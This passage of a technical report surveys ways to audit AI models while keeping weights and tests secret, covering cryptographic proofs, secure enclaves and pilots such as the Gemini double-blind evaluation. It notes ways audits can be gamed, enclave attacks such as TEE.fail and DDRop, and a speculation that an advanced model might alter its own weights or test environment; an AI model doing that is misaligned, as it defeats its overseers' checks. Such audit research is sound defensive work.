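| How would the recommendations change if the training inputs or settings had been different? | Film ratings | $8,456 |

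The last audit takes so much computation because the developer has to train the model twice and prove both runs. The copyright audit compares features that a network extracts from each photograph. If a photograph's features don't match those of a cropped or redrawn copy, the copyright holder gets the wrong answer even though the proof is valid. The audit also covered only photographs from the fine-tuning stage, not the data used to train the public starting model.

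### How large a model can be

Proofs about a model's answers have become much faster. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proving every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor.

In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved inference for the much smaller GPT-2. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured three sizes of GPT-2, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove the answers of commercial services without changing their software. Solberg also describes FlashProve, which Anthropic developed.

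| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU | Yes | Solberg |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small to Large, 16 tokens | 104 to 526 seconds on 32 CPU threads | Yes | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
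| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds on a graphics processor | In part; the argument has gaps | Song |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one graphics processor | Yes | Solberg |

The rows are hard to compare because the systems prove different things. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and the point where the reply stops. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token, the most likely one after a text of 1,024 tokens, and a provider could also cut a reply short and still pass FlashProve's check. Solberg built a competing system, so this account is best read alongside Anthropic's own. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

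Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to generate as the tokens it covers, and costs about 6 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes, and an auditor can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core without having the weights. But each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable is therefore suited to models whose weights are already public.

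The provider also has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary calculations round differently on different machines. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely token as the original at 86 per cent of positions, and its perplexity was 8 per cent higher. An auditor who had tested the original would need to repeat the tests on this version.

Solberg and the FlashProve team prove theorems about their protocols, but a programming mistake could still let a false proof through. For example, 105 and 4 have the same remainder modulo 101, so a provider could pass off 105 as 4 unless the program also checks the size of every number. Solberg tested Sable by forging proofs for small models, using different weights, altered messages and numbers that exploited the remainders, and Sable rejected all the forgeries. According to Solberg, a proof-checking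 program has verified FlashProve's protocol, but its developers have only tested the software that runs it.

Proofs of training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers language models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes 16 to 131 seconds, but each proof is a spot check of selected operations on one 512-token text. A full training run repeats such operations an enormous number of times. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits, but prefers checking a sample or using secure hardware for services that answer many requests.

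### Proofs for a split model

ZKAUDIT and Sable both assume that one party has the whole model. In the retina case, the hospital and the cloud firm would each have to prove their own part. The hospital would commit to the photograph and to the activations at the cut, then prove that its layers produce those activations from the photograph. The firm would prove that its layers produce the diagnosis from the same activations. The auditor would check both proofs and confirm that they refer to the same commitment to the activations. With a U-shaped split, the hospital would add a third proof for the last layers.

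Existing methods could supply the pieces of a cryptographic audit. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's computation layer by layer, and each part of a layer has its own proof of under 4 kilobytes. Proving one of the simpler parts took about 6 seconds. The experiments used layers up to 768 numbers wide, less than a fifth of the width of Llama 3.1 8B.

Proofs of this kind could also support the counts that hospitals report in federated tests and the numbers they send for the label-swap audit. They would not detect reversed labels, because the hospital would commit to the labels as recorded. They also would not reveal that a hospital had left out its most difficult patients. If hospitals had to commit to their test records before receiving the model, they at least could not drop patients after seeing which ones it got wrong.

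## Audits inside secure hardware: protocol and prototype

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor where a program works on readable data at close to normal speed, while the chip encrypts the memory with keys that the machine's owner and operating system do not have. Running an audit in an enclave avoids the slow calculations that a cryptographic audit requires. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that calculating on encrypted numbers can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing. Enclaves lack the mathematical guarantees of cryptography, so the parties have to trust the chip.

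Developers have their own reasons to want this hardware. Irregular, a security company that wrote a guide to such systems with Anthropic, explains that an enclave can hide both a model's weights and users' data from the cloud service that runs the model.

### Measurement and attestation

A hospital that sends photographs to an enclave on the cloud firm's machine cannot look inside to see which program is running. It relies on a measurement, a short value that the chip calculates from the software it loads. Each component changes the value:

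*m*₁ = H(firmware), *m*₂ = H(*m*₁, program),

where H is a hash function. In a toy version, the firmware has the number 7 and the program has the number 4. Each step multiplies the previous value by ten, adds the new number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101, so the measurement is 74. An altered program with the number 5 would give 75, and altered firmware with the number 8 would give 84. Real hashes are far longer, and finding a different program with the same value is practically impossible.

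The chip signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the hardware, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. This signed statement is the attestation. The hospital checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a program it has inspected. The enclave also creates a new pair of encryption keys when it starts, and the attestation includes the public one. The hospital can encrypt its photographs with that key, knowing that only the inspected program can decrypt them.

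For a large model, the protection must also cover the graphics processor (GPU). NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes GPUs with their own signing keys, which the company fuses into the chips during manufacture. A checking service compares reports from the GPU and the main processor with reference values before the developer releases the key to its model. This check normally happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual answers.

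The value of an attestation depends on the software it covers. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program, while its newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine, including the operating system. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to use, but its users have to trust more code. The reference values that an attestation is checked against also have to be current, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* points out.

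### From a secret test to a signed score

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a model when the developer will not reveal the weights and the auditor keeps the questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to answer them. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and questions. The protocol then has three steps.

1. **Preparation.** An enclave starts and publishes its attestation. The developer checks it and sends in the encrypted model. The enclave rounds the weights to make the model smaller, returns an encrypted copy, and publishes a signed statement with the hashes of the original and the copy. A developer whose model already fits in the enclave can skip this step.
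2. **Audit.** A new enclave starts. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps the test program and the model's code from interfering with anything else. It publishes a single score, with a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and shuts down.
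3. **Use.** Another enclave downloads these statements from a public log and loads the developer's model only if its hash matches. A user checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The enclave returns the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

A user who receives a harmful answer can show this statement to a regulator. The statement also confirms which model produced the answer, and unlike the checks on tokens and activations, it does not require the checker to have the weights.

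| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The score and the test's hash | The test questions |
| Auditor | The score and the model's hash | The weights |
| Regulator | The test, the score and the hashes | The weights |
| User | Their own answer, the score and the hashes | The weights and the test questions |
| Owner of the machine | The public log, and the size and timing of encrypted messages | The weights, questions, prompts and answers |

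The single score limits what a dishonest auditor could steal. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits of information. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up 32 billion bits. A test program that hid pieces of the weights in its score would need billions of audits to copy the model, provided the enclave enforced the score's format.

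According to the description, the signature binds the score to the model and the test, but in the published pseudocode for the audit, the enclave signs only the two hashes. Anyone building the system should check that the enclave also signs the score, because otherwise someone could attach a different score to a valid statement.

### What the prototype achieved and cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, an AWS service that runs on CPUs without GPUs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits to save memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarization) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers). They also ran the same compressed model outside an enclave and a 16-bit version on an L40S GPU.

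| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
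| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave did not noticeably change the model's accuracy. The differences between the three runs of the compressed model fall within the margin of error, which is about 4.4 percentage points for a score near 50 per cent on 500 questions. The GPU run scored higher because it used more precise weights and a different text length limit. Some of the enclave's errors were failures to answer in the required format. Excluding these, its accuracy was 57.4 per cent.

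Schnabl and colleagues write in their introduction and conclusion that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure is for an ordinary four-core processor ($2.61, against $0.12 for the GPU). The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from doing without a GPU. The enclave was only 10 per cent slower than four ordinary cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much per token because it needed a larger machine.

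Compression also makes the score a less reliable guide to the model in use, because the preparation step allows a developer to audit the compressed copy and serve the original to users. The signed statements prove that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In this experiment, their accuracy differed by 7.5 points. Their toxicity rates were much closer, at 12 and 13 answers out of 500, but a sample with so few toxic answers could easily miss a real difference.

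### Enclaves that include GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with confidential computing, NVIDIA's name for this protection, to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times ordinary GPU inference. Recent measurements are better. Chrapek and colleagues found that protection reduced the throughput of H100 GPUs by 4 to 8 per cent. A Mozilla team found a larger loss on one H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) shows that throughput fell 15.0 and 17.5 per cent below normal for two models. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the slower, protected speed. The first token of an answer also took 22 to 28 per cent longer to arrive.

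Moving models in and out of the GPU adds more overhead, because the processor has to encrypt the weights each time. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, swapped several models on one H100 and found throughput 45 to 70 per cent higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31 to 41 per cent. An auditor comparing many models would save time by finishing all the tests on one before loading the next.

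NVIDIA now supports protected systems with eight GPUs, including some of the H100's generation, although Schnabl and colleagues had written that protected GPUs could not share a model. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 on a single machine with the protection on and off, keeping everything else the same. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology. NVIDIA tested its B300 and advertises "up to" 98 per cent of normal performance, but its own results include losses of up to 7.5 per cent.

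| Test | Hardware | Throughput lost to protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15.0–17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, swapping models | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software and a larger model | Under 1% in the main test, up to 6.5% in others |
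| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

The software matters so much because the main processor encrypts every instruction it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each one. One 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 instructions for each round of new tokens, adding about 2.2 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the instructions.

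When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the results they exchange. This overhead is heaviest while they process the prompt, so a longer answer spreads it over more tokens. In a single series of tests on eight B200s, performance fell by 14 per cent with 256-token answers and by 1 per cent with 2,048-token answers. Multiple-choice tests, which ask for a single letter, may therefore be among the audits with higher overhead, but Asad and Grunseid did not test answers that short.

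An auditor might also want to fine-tune the model inside the enclave to look for hidden abilities. In January 2025, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* reported that training on four protected GPUs took on average 8.68 times as long as on unprotected ones, and about three times as long after performance tuning. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that protection made each training step 11 to 13 per cent longer with 16-bit numbers and 24 per cent longer with 8-bit numbers. The two studies used different hardware and training methods, so the lower overhead cannot be attributed to any one cause.

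Even a 17.5 per cent loss of speed raises the cost per token by only about 21 per cent if the hourly price stays the same. But these tests measured the speed of the models, and none ran the whole audit protocol. Asad and Grunseid also left out attestation and startup time.

### Trusting the chip and whoever owns it

Parties that use an enclave must still trust the chip's maker. In the prototype, AWS supplied both the enclave technology and the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the result from a maker it trusts. This would make a score harder to forge but increase the risk of a leak, since breaking any one enclave would expose the weights and the questions.

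Researchers have broken enclaves. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes TEE.fail, a 2025 attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read traffic between the processor and its memory. The researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that an attacker could use to make an unprotected GPU appear protected. In September 2026, researchers disclosed DDRop, which uses a cheaper device to make the processor read outdated data from memory. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the researchers forged attestations on Intel's TDX, had more limited success against AMD, and saw no simple software fix. Neither report names AWS Nitro among the broken systems.

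The chip makers reply that their products were never meant to stop someone with physical access to the machine. Intel took this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. This may satisfy a customer who trusts the data centre's staff, but it is a poor answer for an audit in which the cloud firm wants a high score and owns the machine that calculates it. The auditor could insist on running the test in a data centre that neither party controls, but the enclaves that later serve users would need the same protection.

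Some attacks need only control of the server's software. *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that allows such an attack, for which AMD has released fixes. Fixes can take months to reach users. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD's first fixes for two other attacks, Mior and Skyfall, were dated 12 August, but that AMD planned to give server makers the firmware only in November and December. An auditor can refuse attestations from machines that have not installed a fix, because the measurement covers the firmware.

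Side channels are harder to close. They reveal secrets indirectly, for example through a computation's timing or pattern of memory use. AMD responded to *SNPeek*, a toolkit for measuring such leaks, by saying that the techniques were already known and that its enclaves do not promise to prevent them, though its newer chips have some additional defences.

### What a signed score leaves open

A signature, like a cryptographic proof, cannot correct wrong labels or a badly chosen test. A dangerous model could score highly on a test that includes no rare diseases. The regulator sees the test, so it can look for such faults before the audit. If someone finds a fault later, the hashes in the public log identify every affected score.

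A fixed test program also limits how an auditor can follow up on a surprising answer. The program can do some of the exploring itself because the weights are inside the enclave. For example, it could use gradients to search for photographs that fool the model and report only how often it succeeded. The auditor could also submit a series of programs, each based on the last result, though every score reveals a little more about the model. For open-ended questioning, an auditor can use the model as an ordinary user would and keep the signed answers as evidence.

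### Enclaves for a split model

The prototype tested a model that one developer held in full. For the retina model, the hospital and the cloud firm could each encrypt their own layers and send them to the same enclave, along with the auditor's test. The signed statement would list the hashes of both parts. After the audit, each party would run its part in its own enclave, and users could check that the two hashes matched those in the signed statement. If the hospital retrained its layers, their hash would change and the old score would no longer apply.

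The hospital's layers might run on a handheld camera or an old computer without an enclave, in which case users could verify only the cloud firm's part. The model could also run more slowly. Asad and Grunseid explain that a protected GPU cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so anything it sends to another machine must take a slower encrypted route through the main processor. They did not measure this delay, which a U-shaped split would add in both directions for every answer.

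## Case reports: evaluations between organisations that share neither model nor tests

Schnabl and colleagues tested their enclave prototype on an open model and public benchmarks, so neither side had anything confidential to protect. A few organisations have tried similar arrangements with one another, most recently with a commercial model and unpublished tests. These organisations all used PySyft, free software from OpenMined, a non-profit founded in 2017 that develops ways to study data without copying them.

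Developers in such a test worry about protecting their weights and their users' data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' privacy gets too little attention, and that without that privacy people cannot fully trust an evaluator's independence or results.

### Sending code to a company's records

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains how an auditor can query private records without reading them. The company being audited loads the records onto its own server, and mock data with the same columns but invented values. The auditor downloads the mock data, writes a program that works on them and submits it. Someone at the company reads the program and decides whether to run it on the real records. If they approve, the auditor downloads the result.

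The method resembles the US government's research data centres, where a cleared researcher leaves a program with a member of staff, who reviews it, runs it and sends on the results. With PySyft, the auditor does not have to travel and has more freedom than with an ordinary programming interface, which supports only the queries its designers anticipated.

OpenMined illustrates the steps with a tutorial about an imaginary company that has a log of 100 prompts and GPT-2's answers to them. The auditor submits a program that scores the answers for toxicity. The company's reviewer runs the program on the real log, looks at the scores and puts them on the server for the auditor.

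The company can therefore reject the question, or see the answer and then withhold it. Refusing would be reasonable if, for example, the program copied users' messages into its output. A series of harmless-looking requests can also expose one person. If the toxicity scores of all 100 answers add up to 5.0 and those of the first 99 add up to 4.1, the last answer scored 0.9. A careful reviewer would therefore compare each request with earlier ones. But a company could also refuse because the scores are embarrassing, and the tutorial includes no appeal process. An audit contract could require the company to give reasons and allow the auditor to publish refusals.

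The auditor never sees the records, so it must also trust the company to provide the real log. OpenMined outlines five versions of the system, and the last three add ways to verify the results. The tutorial covers only the first, which has no such checks.

Answering some questions requires records from a third organisation. A film service's logs don't show whether its recommendations make people sleep less, so an auditor would have to combine them with someone else's health data. OpenMined proposes doing this in an enclave where every data owner can veto any use of its records. For the retina model, the hospital and the pathology laboratory could compare error rates between ethnic groups this way, but either could block the comparison.

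### A search of EleutherAI's training data

In *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, OpenMined describes trying the approval process with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that hosted a language model's private training data and acted as the developer. The auditor wanted to know whether the data contained information about particular biological agents. Because this was a demonstration, the organisers chose three relatively harmless ones: the common soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes mild illness in most adults.

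The collection had more than 200,000 documents. Most came from the web, and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supplied a private set with many references to the three agents. The auditor wrote a keyword search using mock data, and EleutherAI approved it and ran it on the real documents.

The search used TF-IDF, a standard method that gives more weight to rare words. In its usual form, a document's score for a word is the number of times the word appears in it, multiplied by the word's weight, log(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of documents and *d* is the number that contain the word. With 200,000 documents and logarithms to base 10, a word found in 20 of them has a weight of 4, and a word found in half of them about 0.3.

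| Search term | Share of all documents returned | Returned documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

The search worked best for "subtilis", probably because writers have fewer ways of referring to it. For RSV, about eight of every nine documents returned were irrelevant, and the search missed 40 per cent of the relevant ones. Many of the missed documents were about products and laboratory reagents. OpenMined reports about 60 flagged documents, but the shares in the table add up to about 140, so either the searches returned many of the same documents or one of the figures is wrong.

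These results were good enough to answer the main question, whether the data contained the agents at all. But the organisers could calculate the error rates only because they already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, a search might find nothing because the material was absent or because the search was poor. OpenMined therefore advises auditors to test their programs on their own data first.

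EleutherAI inspected the flagged documents and gave the auditor only a summary, so the auditor could not read the documents themselves to find out why the search had failed. OpenMined suggests that developers could release a small sample for this purpose. The auditor also had no way to confirm that EleutherAI had run the search as written, on the promised data. OpenMined leaves that problem to future work.

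### GPT-2 and five rows of biology data in an enclave

In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and staff of the UK's AISI tried running a test in a secure enclave, so that neither Anthropic nor AISI would have to send its material to the other. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Anthropic provided GPT-2 in place of its own models, and AISI hosted five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a confidential test.

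Each organisation kept its material and a mock version of it on its own server. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions and submitted it with rules about which inputs it could use, who could receive the output and how it could run. Anthropic and AISI each reviewed and signed the code, and could check the enclave's attestation for themselves. Their servers then sent the encrypted model and questions to the enclave, which ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down. Both organisations could read a log of every action.

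Writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent waiting for the transfer, the computation and the result. Trask and colleagues conclude that future work should concentrate on the approval process. They had also planned to consider how long each organisation took to get permission for the pilot, but they give no figure. Getting permission could easily be the slowest part, especially for a company risking its real weights.

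The participants met several practical obstacles:

- To connect the servers, they had to change firewall rules, and the organisations at both ends of each connection had to approve it.
- They found the security information too technical, and asked for something as simple as the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website.
- The researcher could see the model's entire architecture. This did not matter for GPT-2, but a company might want to hide the design of its own models.

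In larger tests, the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about a model, and the parties would also have to agree on how to schedule the work and who would pay for it.

Trask and colleagues do not report GPT-2's answers or a score, and five questions were too few to produce a meaningful score. The team believed that this was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. The test showed that the software worked and that the staff could agree on a program, but OpenMined later acknowledged that it did not show that either organisation would entrust a real secret to an enclave.

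### Gemini and two secret sets of prompts

Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on 27 August 2026. The company claims in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) the first double-blind evaluation of a "proprietary, frontier class AI model", meaning that the auditor cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the prompts.

Two organisations evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined supplied the PySyft software, and Google supplied the model and the cloud service.

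In the joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously that they believe nobody had previously used enclaves to protect both one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark. They mention that MedPerf, MLCommons' medical platform, had already tested encrypted medical-imaging models in a Google enclave. Their claim to be first therefore depends on the term "frontier-class", which is a generous description of Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model that Google released in 2025.

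The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Secrecy matters because benchmark questions can leak into training, and Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. They also cite a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. Secret prompts would not prevent this selective reporting, because a developer could test many versions in an enclave and publish only the highest score.

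The evaluation with AVERI ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single H100. Google loaded the uncompressed weights, whereas the results from Schnabl and colleagues' prototype depended on a compressed copy.

### Approving code that the other side cannot read

In the 2024 pilot, both organisations could read all the code. Google wanted to keep some of its code secret, so the 2026 design lets each party hide parts of its program. A tool checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list might allow addition and multiplication but nothing that opens a network connection, so hidden code could do arithmetic on the auditor's prompts but could not send them to Google.

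Such a list limits where the data can go, but it does not show that the hidden code does what the developer claims. For example, the hidden code could make the model more cautious than the version Google sells. The technical report describes no check that the model in the enclave matched the public one.

The team could not apply the list to everything. Some of Google's code was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so nobody outside Google could fully inspect the program that handled the secret prompts. Google told AVERI, which accepted the limitation.

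Two other safeguards were incomplete. The design lets outsiders rebuild the enclave's software from public source code and confirm that they get the same measurement. But Google's builds require private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce them exactly. The design also has each participant verify the attestation independently, but in the pilot Google's own service signed and verified it.

These gaps matter because Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts, was also the cloud provider in this pilot. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. AVERI therefore depended on Google's honesty more than the term "double-blind" suggests, though far less than if it had sent the prompts through Google's ordinary interface.

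### What the Gemini pilot reported

Trask and colleagues do not say how many prompts either auditor used or how the model scored. They give the version of the MLCommons benchmark as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. Their figure for the enclave's overhead, less than 5 per cent, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. Isaac and colleagues direct readers to Trask and colleagues' report for the findings, but those findings are about the procedure. As in 2024, the main obstacle was human work, in this case legal agreements and code review. Trask and colleagues do not say how long these took.

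A diagram of the method shows the enclave sending the auditor only aggregate scores, but in the experiment as described, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

This arrangement lets the auditor notice strange answers that an average would hide, but it protects the weights less. A dishonest auditor's program could hide far more information about the weights in thousands of words of text than in the single score that Schnabl and colleagues' enclave releases. The developer would have to catch this when reviewing the program.

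Reading the answers could also have let AVERI write follow-up prompts, but the report does not mention any exploratory testing or state whether new prompts would need approval. New code would need approval, since both parties must approve every program, and Google could then learn something about the auditor's line of inquiry by reviewing the code.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could one day stop an advanced model from altering its own weights or test environment, because the measurement would no longer match. But the chip takes that measurement as the software loads, so the enclave would have to repeat it to catch a later change.

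### What each auditor could observe

| Case | Model's answers | Scores or summaries | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined's tutorial | Mock answers only | Toxicity scores | No | No |
| EleutherAI's training data | None, because the search did not use the model | Summary of the flagged documents | No | No |
| AISI and Anthropic pilot | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Hidden in the enclave, but already public |
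| Gemini, tested by AVERI | Yes | AVERI's own judgments | None reported | No |

The published accounts do not describe any test of a model's internal computation. AVERI had roughly the same black-box access as an ordinary customer, except that Google was not meant to see AVERI's prompts. EleutherAI's auditor could search training data that customers never see, but could not query the model.

An approved program in an enclave could also read the activations. Tinfoil (2026), an enclave hosting company, describes a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, that would let an auditor record activations and steer the model by changing them. Controls on outgoing data would limit what the auditor could take away. This is a proposal, and Tinfoil has a commercial interest in enclaves, but the design addresses a need that the Gemini pilot did not meet. For the retina model, the hospital and the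 cloud firm would both have to approve such a program, because each would be exposing its own layers.

### Willing partners and their own accounts

The participants wrote all these accounts themselves. Half of the Gemini report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and its lead author lists both Google and OpenMined, which has received funding from Google. The auditors were also authors, and the report acknowledges that there was code they could not inspect, but an outsider cannot tell whether AVERI could have insisted on better terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between AI companies and outside evaluators, who work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest.

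The pilots show, as a laboratory experiment cannot, that at least one company will agree to put a commercial model in an enclave with someone else's secret test. Google did this, which required its lawyers, engineers and security staff to agree.

All the partners wanted the pilots to succeed, however, and none of the accounts describes a rejected program, a disputed score or an attempt to cheat. In a dispute, the company could refuse to approve the auditor's code. Whoever launched the enclave could also switch it off, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The accounts do not explain what the auditor could do in either case.

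The pilots also provide little evidence about larger systems. The Gemini model ran on one GPU, while the largest models need many connected machines, a setup Trask and colleagues plan to try next. Organisations have little reason to publish a pilot that failed during legal review, so a few published successes cannot show how often such attempts fail.

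## Deployed systems: what operators can still measure

The pilots lasted only as long as a single test. Apple, Google and Meta run services every day in which the company has the whole model but promises that it cannot see what people ask or what the model answers. Google also trains and tests some models on data that stays on users' phones. The companies' technical documents describe what their staff can still measure. These documents cover real products, but companies rarely publish their failures, and Google and Meta hired the firms that reviewed their systems.

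### Testing a keyboard's predictions on phones

Google trains some of the models in its phone keyboard by federated learning. It can also test them on the phones by federated evaluation, without collecting what people type. Wang and colleagues quote Google's description of such tests as measuring a model's quality "against real-world data when that data is not available in a data center". For a keyboard, each phone could compare the model's predictions with the words the person typed next and report the share that were correct.

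A test like this can catch a faulty model before release. Engineers can run the new model and the current one on the same phones, and keep the current one if the new one does worse. But an average can hide a failure that affects few people. Suppose the current model predicts 20 per cent of words correctly for everyone. The new model is just as accurate for most people, but predicts only 10 per cent correctly for the 2 per cent of users who write in a particular language. The average falls from 20 to 19.8 per cent, which could pass for ordinary variation. Separate results for each language would reveal the problem, but each result would come from fewer phones, and any noise added for privacy would distort it more.

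Google now collects some statistics through what it calls confidential federated analytics. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how open-source software processes individual records inside secure enclaves and releases only anonymous statistics, such as totals with added noise. Outsiders can verify these privacy properties, so they could confirm that Google's staff see only these statistics, but not that Google chose a good measure of quality or that it withdraws a model when the results look bad.

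### Apple's approved logs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. At an ordinary cloud company, engineers can log in to a faulty server and might accidentally copy someone's messages while fixing it. Apple explains in *Private Cloud Compute*, an overview it wrote before the service launched, that it left out the remote login and debugging tools that would make this possible. The servers also have no general-purpose logging system. The only logs and metrics that can leave a server are those Apple has specified in advance and reviewed. The server deletes the request and the answer once it has replied.

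Apple may still collect the approximate size of a request and its answer, the features involved, and how long the request took. According to Apple, these records contain nothing about the content and are not linked to the user's account. Engineers can use them to detect that the service has slowed down, but not that its summaries have become less accurate. Because Apple has to approve each metric in advance, its engineers have to guess what might go wrong. If an unexpected fault appears, they cannot look through old requests to find out when it began.

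Apple compensates for this secrecy by letting outsiders inspect the software. It records the measurement of every program in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and an iPhone sends requests only to servers whose attested software is in the log. Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update becomes available, so iPhones may send requests to servers running a new version for weeks before researchers can examine it.

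Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running the server software on a Mac, where researchers can modify and debug it. Apple also released the source code of the program that filters the logs. A researcher could test a privacy claim directly by entering an invented message, following it through the software, and checking whether any of it appears in the logs. But the tools run demonstration models, so researchers could learn little from their answers about the quality of the models that serve the public.

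Apple's rewards for reporting faults have the same emphasis. Apple pays up to $1 million for a way to take control of a server through a request, and up to $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure caused by a configuration mistake. All the published categories concern security or privacy, and none covers a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

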